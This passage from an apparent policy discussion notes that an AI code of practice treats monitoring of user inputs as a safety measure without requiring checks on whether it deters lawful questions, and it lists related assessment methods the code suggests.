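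The same code lists monitoring users' inputs as an example of a safety measure, but does not specifically ask companies to check whether this monitoring discourages lawful questions. A company could still check this under the code, which also suggests surveys of how models affect people, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and joint studies with independent researchers.
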